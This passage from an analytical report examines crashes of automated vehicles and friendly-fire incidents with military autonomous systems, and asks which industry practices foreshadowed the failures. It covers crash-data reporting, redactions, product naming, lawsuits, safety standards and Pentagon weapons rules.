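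The board also wants cars to record whether the automation was on, what alerts it gave and whether any safety system had a fault. Federal rules on event data recorders require a record of the car's speed, but still require none of this. NHTSA amended those rules in 2024 to lengthen the recording from five seconds to 20, but added no data about automation.

In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies report crashes and the miles driven with automation engaged. NHTSA later required companies to report crashes but not mileage. In 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation and rated NHTSA's action unacceptable.

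### Reports that arrived months late

Crash data doesn't help a regulator until the company reports it. On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crash. NHTSA's standing order then allowed one or five days, depending on the harm. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

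Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had since fixed. This is plausible, because automated systems fail and a company trying to hide crashes would be unlikely to report them in bulk later. But in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent that October, NHTSA asked about much more than one technical fault. It requested a history of every outage since August 2021, details of in-car communication modules that might have failed, and confirmation that Tesla had finished searching older data that its systems had missed.

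It can be unclear when Tesla had "notice" of a crash. If a car sends a crash signal to a company server and no employee looks at it, Tesla could argue that the reporting period has not begun. If an unread signal does not count as notice, a company can delay its reporting deadlines by leaving crash signals unread. NHTSA asked Tesla for the date it first received notice of each crash and, for some reports, the date the first employee was told.

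NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla had blamed the crash on a drunk driver, but if the automation had been on, Tesla would have had to report it even if the driver was drunk. Companies must report even allegations they have not confirmed.

Late reports can delay safety work. NHTSA's list of potentially late reports includes at least one of the crashes it used in its visibility investigation of Full Self-Driving. Tesla took seven months to report the fatal crash in that investigation, and did not begin work on its improved detector until the day after it reported the crash. An earlier report might not have produced an earlier fix, but nobody outside Tesla could ask for a fix until they knew about the crash.

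### Redacted accounts

NHTSA can read the complete crash report even when the public version is almost blank. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's design domain. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

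Tesla detects far more of its crashes than Ford does but publishes far less about each one, which makes the two approaches hard to compare.

Lambert has identified some of the crashes anyway by matching the place, time and vehicle in the public data with local news reports. This can reveal who died and where, but it rarely explains what the software did. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, September 2026) described two deaths in crashes where Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stopped in live traffic lanes. A car might stop there because the driver had ignored its warnings, because the software had made an error, or because traffic had stopped. Each would call for a different remedy, but Tesla had redacted the reasons.

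When the *Washington Post* sued for the records, Tesla opposed their release on commercial grounds, arguing that rivals could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive. The argument has some merit, but crash narratives sorted by software version would help safety researchers as well as competitors see which changes had worked.

In April 2026 a federal judge largely accepted the argument, ruling that the narratives and the hardware and software versions were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. But the judge found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the design domain data would cause such harm (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026)). That data would help outsiders check how often Tesla's systems crash on roads where they are not designed to work.

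The ruling makes it harder to blame the secrecy on Tesla alone, since NHTSA had joined Tesla in asking the court to keep the records confidential. In a letter two months later, Senators Markey and Blumenthal pointed out that the agency's chief counsel reviews each confidentiality claim, and asked why NHTSA allows Tesla to redact so much. NHTSA could also set different disclosure terms in the regulation it plans to base on the order.

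Tesla's robotaxis offer a small test of whether disclosure does the damage the company fears. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) could report little about one crash except that the car had hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight. Tesla was then the only robotaxi operator that redacted every crash narrative. In May it released all 17. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, according to Electrek, but a few were more worrying. For months the redactions had hidden evidence that mostly favoured Tesla and left readers to judge the service by its crash count.

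Tesla has not applied the lesson consistently. On September 3, 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that they met federal safety standards, and whether it had decided that some standards did not apply (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). The agency sent 21 questions, but the public version of Tesla's response contained no information (Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026)). Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so this response may be the main evidence that the Cybercab complies, and only the regulator can read it.

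### What a name tells the driver

Most drivers never read a crash report, and many don't read the manual, but they do know what the feature is called. Names and advertisements are therefore part of what a company tells the public about its product, and they reach far more people than the warnings do.

NHTSA's investigation found that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, and said this may lead people to trust the system too much. Other carmakers generally chose words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver still has work to do. NHTSA treated the name as one part of a design that encouraged inattention. It did not try to measure how many crashes the name had caused, which would be very hard because Tesla buyers may differ from other drivers.

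The California DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with advertisements that used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and claimed the car could make trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat. The department said the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements ran and still could not, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*.

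Tesla argued that the First Amendment protected its advertising and that the regulator had misread the ads (Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*). The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so the first argument depended on the second. Tesla could point to its repeated instruction that drivers must supervise the car, but if it had to keep correcting the impression left by the product's name, it could have chosen another name.

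After a five-day hearing, an administrative law judge sided with the California DMV and wrote that Tesla was following a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The state accounted for about 11% of Tesla's worldwide deliveries in the first nine months of 2025, so even a short suspension of sales would have been expensive.

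The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed that the company would avoid suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

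The threat worked, but the change came more than two years after the accusations of November 2023, and Tesla did not lose a day of sales. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The new name is more accurate, but "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving", and the name is still much less clear than "driver assistance".

Customers are also suing over the older claims. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to decertify the classes of buyers, arguing that there is no proof they all saw the disputed statement on its website (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). That argument is fair for the website statement but weaker for the product names, which every buyer saw.

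### Benavides v. Tesla

One lawsuit concerned both the marketing and the crash data. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, neither of whom was in the Tesla. Insurance Journal reports that the jury's August 2025 verdict came to $243 million.

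The defence law firm WSHB describes the verdict as the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

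That refusal to settle led to a trial, where the jury weighed internal Tesla evidence against the company's marketing, as Electrek notes. Court files can therefore give the public a richer record than anything a regulator publishes, but only for the few cases that do not settle.

The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding data that the car had recorded about the crash, a dispute covered in Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025). Tesla had said it did not have the data, but the plaintiffs' forensic expert later recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. The evidence does not rule that out, and NHTSA's inquiry into late reports suggests that Tesla did sometimes lose track of its own crash data. Either way, the family needed an expert and years of litigation to obtain a record that the car had made automatically.

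Tesla's main defence was that McGee caused the crash by speeding, looking for his phone, and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla told the court that carmakers should not have to pay for the actions of reckless drivers. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups support the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that were not standard in the industry. The objection is serious because a jury looking back at a death can always think of one more safeguard. It is weaker here because, 19 months before the crash, the NTSB had asked Tesla for better driver monitoring and limits on where Autopilot could operate. Those requests were not binding,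 but Tesla knew about the hazard and ways to reduce it.

The punitive damages may be more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation contends in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment, and stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, the limit they say Florida law requires. The jury's punitive award was about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. Limiting it to three times that share would reduce it to about $128 million without disturbing the finding that Tesla was partly at fault.

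## Which practices were visible before the failures

The *Benavides* jury judged one company's part in one death. To say that a practice predicted failures is a broader claim. In its weak sense, "predicted" means only that somebody saw trouble coming. Missy Cummings, an engineer who later advised NHTSA on safety, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that she urged a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles a few weeks before the Williston crash. But a warning about a whole industry doesn't identify which cars will crash, or why.

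A practice predicts failure in the strong sense if companies that have it go on to have more failures than companies that don't. Showing this would require comparable crash rates for dozens of companies, which nobody has published. A more modest approach is to apply three tests to each practice.

- **Timing.** Someone could observe the practice before the harm. It matters who, because a company's engineers can act on what they know privately, while regulators and buyers usually have only what the company discloses.
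- **Comparison.** The practice was more common where the harm occurred than where it did not. All of these companies used cameras before their cars crashed, so timing alone proves nothing.
- **Mechanism.** We know how the practice could cause that kind of harm, preferably from crash data or an experiment.

The table gives the earliest date when each practice was visible to outsiders, unless otherwise noted. "After" means the practice became visible only after the harm in the top row, and "unknown" marks a gap in the public record.

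| Practice | Uber | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving | BlueCruise | Cruise | Waymo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harm* | *March 2018* | *Crashes from 2018* | *November 2023* | *February–March 2024* | *October 2023* | *School buses, autumn 2025* | |
| Design domain not enforced | Unknown | September 2017 | October 2024 (after) | No, in hands-free mode | Unknown | No | Passes all three |
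| Weak monitoring of the supervising driver | By 2019 (after) | September 2017 | March 2024 (after) | March 2026 (after) | No driver | No driver | Passes all three, narrowly |
| Backup removed | Late 2017, inside Uber | Mid-2021 (after) | Mid-2021 | No | By August 2023 | By 2020 | Plausible |
| Changes released without tests of affected cases | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Fault public December 2025 (after), tests unknown | Plausible |
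| Optional or reversible fix | No | April 2024 (after) | No | No | No | No | Plausible |
| Name ahead of capability | No | By 2016 | By 2020 | No | No | No | Plausible |
| Slow or partial reporting | Unknown | By 2024 (after) | August 2025 (after) | March 2026 (after) | October 2023 (after) | December 2025 (after) | Fails on timing |

### Permissive operation with weak monitoring

The two practices that pass all three tests are letting the system operate outside the conditions it was designed for and monitoring the driver weakly. The NTSB identified both in Autopilot in September 2017, before every crash in NHTSA's review. How they lead to crashes is also well understood. The car drives in places where it cannot perceive some hazards, and it does too little to correct a driver who has stopped watching for them.

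Hands-free BlueCruise is the useful comparison for design domains because it works only on certain roads, which largely rules out crashes like the one at Williston. The NTSB called this restriction beneficial because it does not depend on drivers obeying the manual.

The evidence that weak monitoring passes the comparison test is less strong. NHTSA found that Autopilot combined weak checks with permissive operation more than other makers' systems did, but it compared designs more closely than crash rates. IIHS rated the safeguards of 11 of 14 Level 2 systems "poor", yet nine carmakers each reported fewer than ten crashes. Either weak safeguards are not enough to cause many crashes, or those carmakers fail to detect most of them.

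BlueCruise also shows how hard it can be to recognise weak monitoring in advance. Ford had fitted the kind of camera that safety investigators wanted, but the NTSB calculated that the San Antonio driver still looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. A simple timed test in the car could have revealed that a 0.2-second glance reset the timer, but no public test appears to have done so before the crash.

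Ford pointed out that one of the two drivers was impaired by alcohol and said it would give the NTSB's recommendations "serious consideration", according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. Ford also said that drivers are always responsible for adjusting their speed to the conditions, ArcaMax reported. The point about alcohol applies to the Philadelphia crash but not to the one in San Antonio, where the driver was sober.

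### Missing backups

Uber's crash is the clearest example of how removing redundancy can cause harm. The company had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and taken the second operator out of the car, and either safeguard might have saved the pedestrian. Uber's managers knew about both changes before the crash.

Tesla's removal of radar was public more than two years before the fatal low-visibility crash of November 2023. In the lecture slides *Are we there yet*, Cummings calls self-driving with cameras alone "a non-starter". A good test of that claim would compare crash rates in fog and glare for similar Teslas with and without radar, but NHTSA has not published those rates. For ordinary frontal collisions, the evidence suggests that the lack of radar was not the main cause, since NHTSA found crashes in which the driver took evasive action late or not at all with every version of Tesla's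 hardware.

A second sensor also helps only if the software uses its readings. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected that reading and used a guess based on the dimensions of an ordinary bus, Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum.

Cruise and Waymo both removed the human backup, yet Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Cruise plausibly removed it too early, but the table cannot show that removing it is a warning sign in itself.

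### Practices that are only plausible

Waymo's August 2025 release shows one way a software release can lead to a failure, but outsiders could not have predicted the problem because companies rarely publish which tests they run before a release. We still don't know whether Waymo skipped the relevant test or ran one that missed the fault. Regression testing could become a useful predictor of failures if regulators required companies to disclose their tests.

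An optional fix can fail if owners don't turn it on. Tesla's Autopilot remedy is the only optional fix among the six systems, though, and NHTSA disclosed the opt-in at the same time as the crashes that followed the remedy. Making a fix compulsory doesn't ensure that it works either, since Waymo installed its school bus fix on every car and still had violations.

Product names were the easiest practice to see in advance. Their effect is hard to separate from everything else about Tesla, because it is the only one of the five companies whose product names regulators challenged. The NTSB says lack of familiarity was not a factor in any of the Level 2 crashes it has investigated, although a misleading name should do the most harm to people who don't understand the system. It argues that drivers learn to trust a system by using it. The name may still influence who buys the car and what they try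 in the first week.

Reporting a crash late may contribute to later crashes, though it cannot cause the one being reported. Tesla, for example, began improving its visibility detector only after it reported a death seven months late. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson were still asking in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

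### Koopman and Cummings on why robotaxis fail

Cruise blamed the human driver who first hit the pedestrian in San Francisco. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reviewed the engineering report Cruise commissioned and found several points where the robotaxi could have done better.

The pedestrian had crossed the Cruise car's lane a few seconds earlier. During the 2.6 seconds she was in it, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it reached her path. The software also predicted paths for her and for the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The other car hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. If the Cruise car had braked at once, it would have missed her. After running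 over her, it paused for about a twentieth of a second and drove off again, which gave the remote staff no time to intervene.

Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was bizarre, as they suggested, but the car needed only a rule to stay still after hitting what might be a person until someone had checked. Even according to the commissioned report, an attentive human driver would not have driven on.

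Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety operators prematurely and had ample warning, including repeated interference with emergency crews. In August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger, and the California DMV asked the company to scale back. Koopman thinks an operator could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe operator is a reason to doubt that people supervise well, but this task would have been easier, because someone who has just felt the car run over something does not need sustained vigilance to keep a foot on the brake.

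Those warnings are only weakly linked to the October crash, because many of the complaints were about cars that stopped and got in the way, while this car did its worst damage by moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. That is speculation, but Waymo's school bus fault also came from a rule meant to prevent obstruction, in that case of buses. In both cases, a reasonable measure against obstruction made a car move when it should have stayed still. A regulator who presses a company to fix blocked streets should therefore also ask how the car will detect when it must not move.

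Koopman acknowledges that the law firm interviewed only Cruise's own people and that the engineering report is heavily redacted in places. He recommends assuming that both sources present Cruise as favourably as possible.

Cummings argues more generally in IEEE Spectrum that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, whose mistakes can go unnoticed until the wrong situation arises. Uber's failure to allow for jaywalkers and Waymo's August release both fit this argument well. She also argues that AI failures are hard to predict, that statistical guesses are a poor substitute for judgement under uncertainty, that models need maintenance as streets and vehicles change, and that a stopped car can disrupt a whole city.

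Part of her case is now out of date. In 2023 she wrote that self-driving cars were rear-ended about twice as often as human-driven ones, and linked this to needless braking. In the IIHS study of crashes through 2024, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven ones. The Waymo recalls have since strengthened her argument about hidden programming errors, which does not depend on the rear-end figure.

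### Safety cases and UL 4600

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) warned that an impressive demonstration does not replace testing, and called for clear criteria and certification before public release. Koopman prefers the safety case. He led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 for vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision.

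UL 4600 provides long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and a company's safety case must address each relevant one or justify leaving it out. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. The standard also requires companies to attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to their claims and to keep checking them after release. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test.

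A safety case might claim that a robotaxi stays stopped for a school bus until the bus's signals end. The evidence might be several hundred simulated and staged encounters, rerun for every software release, and the indicator might be the number of early departures per thousand real encounters. One early departure would count as evidence against the claim, and the developer should specify in the safety case how it will respond, such as by keeping the cars away from school routes. As far as the public record shows, Waymo had no such rule to restrict its cars between the first known incident and the finished repair.

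The standard would have been less useful for Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and BlueCruise, which it doesn't cover because a human supervises them. Companies also write their own safety cases. Waymo published its approach to building one in 2023, two years before the school bus fault. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier industrial disasters, lists symbolic compliance and easily gamed standards among the hazards, and a safety case can become either.

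An article in Scientific American proposes that state or federal regulators approve safety cases before deployment. Companies would also have to report near misses and keep their cars out of conditions in which the cars had not been shown to drive safely. The main objection is the harm from delay. Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that overconfidence in our own driving is slowing a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. That argument is strong for a fleet with Waymo's crash record but much weaker for Level 2 systems, for which independent research has found little or no added benefit.

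### How much six systems can show

The warnings were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation without identifying a defect, or any incident in which the system had not performed as designed. Eight months later the NTSB criticised that design after examining the Williston crash. Both agencies knew that Autopilot needed an attentive driver and could not reliably handle crossing traffic, but they disagreed about whether that was a fault in the product. NHTSA did not reach a view close to the NTSB's until 2023.

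Accident analysis has a related weakness. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) works back from the Tempe crash to look for hidden failures at every level, from the car to the bodies overseeing it. Such a search will nearly always find some, because every organisation has them, and the method does not examine companies that had no crash.

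The table has the same problem, since all six systems in it failed. Suppose instead that three had failed and three had not. A practice present in exactly three systems would match the failures perfectly by luck one time in 20. With seven such practices, all independent, the chance of at least one perfect match would be about 30%. The comparison test therefore has to rely on evidence from outside the table, such as NHTSA's tests of other makers' cars.

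Exposure also differs greatly. Tesla's customers have driven more than 8.2 billion miles on Full Self-Driving, against Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. A fault that killed one person every 500 million miles would cause about 16 deaths in the first fleet, but would have a 58% chance of causing none in the second. Publicity is uneven too. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) observes that a robotaxi's mistake makes headlines while far more common human mistakes do not, so small faults in famous fleets are more likely to enter the record.

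### Is it culture?

Consumer software culture doesn't explain the failures well on its own. Ford had several of these faults even though it didn't update its software often. Waymo updates its software often and has a low crash rate. Its faults recurred after repairs, but only one of the two best-documented faults began with a recent release.

Specific practices explain the failures better than consumer software culture does. Uber's test car and Tesla's and Ford's products all relied on a poorly monitored person as the backup, so engineers can see what to change.

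Some safety researchers would object that practices are symptoms of underlying attitudes. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) defines safety culture as the attitudes and beliefs of a system's creators towards safety, and quotes the view that it is "the most important to fix" to prevent future accidents. But outsiders usually infer those attitudes from the accident, so using them to explain it is circular. *Unsafe at any AUC* partly avoids this problem by recommending measures that an inspector could look for in advance, such as senior safety posts, traceable processes and rewards for employees who raise doubts. Before the Tempe crash, an inspector could have noticed that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division.

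Culture is most useful for explaining Cruise's conduct after its crash. According to Koopman, more than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time it was briefing regulators and the press. No design practice explains why they didn't make sure regulators knew too. The law firm Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things. Regulators might detect that attitude earlier by checking how fully a company reports minor incidents, when it has less to lose by being frank.

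## Whether the lessons hold for military autonomous systems

Armies relied on soldiers to supervise automated machines decades before carmakers asked the same of drivers. Some of the best documented cases of a weapon striking the wrong target involve the US Army's Patriot, which launches missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. The Army fielded it in 1984 after a conventional military development programme, so consumer software culture can't explain its failures. That makes Patriot a good test of whether the practices behind the car crashes also cause harm outside that culture.

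### Patriot's friendly-fire deaths in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed what went wrong but also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage.

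Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software tracks and classifies an object but can't fire until a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the developers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems.

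Patriot operates at much lower altitudes than Safeguard did, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army was confident in it after the war. In automated driving terms, the Army was using software outside the domain its designers intended.

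The setting mattered so much because friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only about one in 20,000 sorties but 18% of its 11 engagements. If it had wrongly engaged one sortie in 1,000, it would have fired at 41 friendly aircraft and nine missiles. The same software would look excellent in a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby.

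The Army expected crews to catch the software's classification errors, but gave them little independent information to do so. The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly throughout the campaign, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars and command posts, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

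After losing the Tornado, commanders kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before anything fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only for crews to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead.

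The improvised safeguard added a human decision, but the person making it didn't realise it was the decision to fire. Tesla drivers who switched off Autosteer by accident similarly misjudged which parts of the automation were still running. An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

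### A warning from 1992

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what automation research implied for air defence, and urged the Army to be cautious about Patriot's automatic mode. He says his warning had no effect. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. A specialist on the team that investigated the shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

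This is Hawley's own account of his foresight, and the paper was unpublished in 1992, so only people inside the Army could have acted on it. He also writes that researchers can predict quite well what kinds of error a design will produce, but are very poor at predicting when the errors will happen or how many there will be. The NTSB's 2017 findings on Autopilot have the same limit.

The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. As of 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and Hawley reported that the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. He also concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated, which applies equally to a car with a distracted driver.

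The immediate response in 2003 was harsher than any car recall. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but approval could easily have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested. Ford and Uber also had to choose between false alarms and missed hazards, but a car can usually drive on after braking needlessly, while a Patriot unit that holds fire may let a missile reach a crowded base.

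The Navy initially blamed the crew when the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), which links military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software.

### Drone boats and falling drones

Newer evidence comes from companies that work much more like software firms. In July 2025 the Navy tested autonomous boats from two rivals, Saronic and BlackSea, off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, describes the collision from videos.

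Weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents combined human error with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

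A fault of that kind is easy to miss when one company builds the boat and another supplies the software that commands it, because each can test its own product thoroughly and never see the failure. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the incidents.

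Anduril, a defence start-up last valued at $30 billion, had similar trouble with Lattice, its command software. In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported the incident, and The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises that report. Going idle is sensible on an empty test range. In a shipping lane or under fire it could be the most dangerous response, and the boat that stalled in July was hit because it had stopped. Robotaxi designers face the same difficulty, since a stopped car can block a fire engine.

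Anduril's aircraft have failed too. Two of its Altius drones, which can carry munitions, crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025. One fell from 2.4 kilometres, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, and the other spiralled to the ground. Soldiers in Ukraine found that the company's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

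Anduril told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that failures were a natural and intentional part of testing. It said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. British officials report that Ukraine's navy is satisfied with Altius, though Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment (DroneXL, 2025).

Anduril's defence is a good one for failures on the test range. Engineers run tests to find faults before anyone depends on the product, and counting those faults against a company would penalise it for testing, much as crash reporting can penalise a carmaker for detecting crashes. The defence does not cover Ghost's trouble in Ukraine, where soldiers discovered the weakness while using it. The 2,000 hours are also hard to interpret without knowing how many crashes occurred during them.

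None of these incidents killed anyone, and most of the details come from unnamed sources or leaked material. The incidents show that integration faults reach Navy and Air Force tests, but they can't establish that commercial firms build less reliable weapons than traditional contractors, because nobody has published comparable failure rates.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over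 the use of force".

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator before continuing. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. This last requirement seems to address the problem with the order that led to the firing on the F-18.

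Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. American car regulation has no equivalent check. The officials must verify, among other things, that the makers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

Some weapons are exempt from that review, though not from testing. They include systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles, if an operator supervises them. A new weapon resembling Patriot would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave people little time to decide, but it covers the type of weapon with the best documented record of killing friendly aircrew. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military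 need.

Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive's 2023 revision turned a vague process into a clear procedure without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones. It also urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers.

### Which changes require new tests

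Under car law, an update is mostly examined after it has caused trouble, while the directive sets out in advance which changes to a weapon require more work.

| Change | What must follow |
|---|---|
| Algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved | New senior review before development and again before fielding |
| A modification makes an existing weapon autonomous | Senior review, unless the weapon is exempt |
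| Any change after initial operational testing | Tests that critical safety features have not degraded |
| A new or revised operating state | Extra tests of how the weapon behaves in that state |
| A change in how the weapon moves between states | Possibly a new operational test of the whole system |
| The environment changes but the weapon does not | Monitoring, and more tests if confidence requires them |

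The third row is a regression testing requirement that no American rule imposes on cars. The fifth row would catch problems like the one in 2003, when returning a launcher from standby to ready was harmless in one mode but caused it to fire in the other.

The word "substantially" is the weak point. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, and its engineers had no apparent reason to think of school buses. A weapons developer could make an equally modest change to a tracking algorithm, judge that the existing approval covered it, and skip the senior review. Regression tests would still be required, but they would reveal the fault only if someone had listed the affected behaviour as a critical safety feature.

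The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office assesses weapons independently of the services that buy them, directs much of this testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support to eliminate work he considered redundant. The directive's requirements did not change, but far fewer people remained to decide which updates needed testing and to examine the results.

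### The 2026 push for speed

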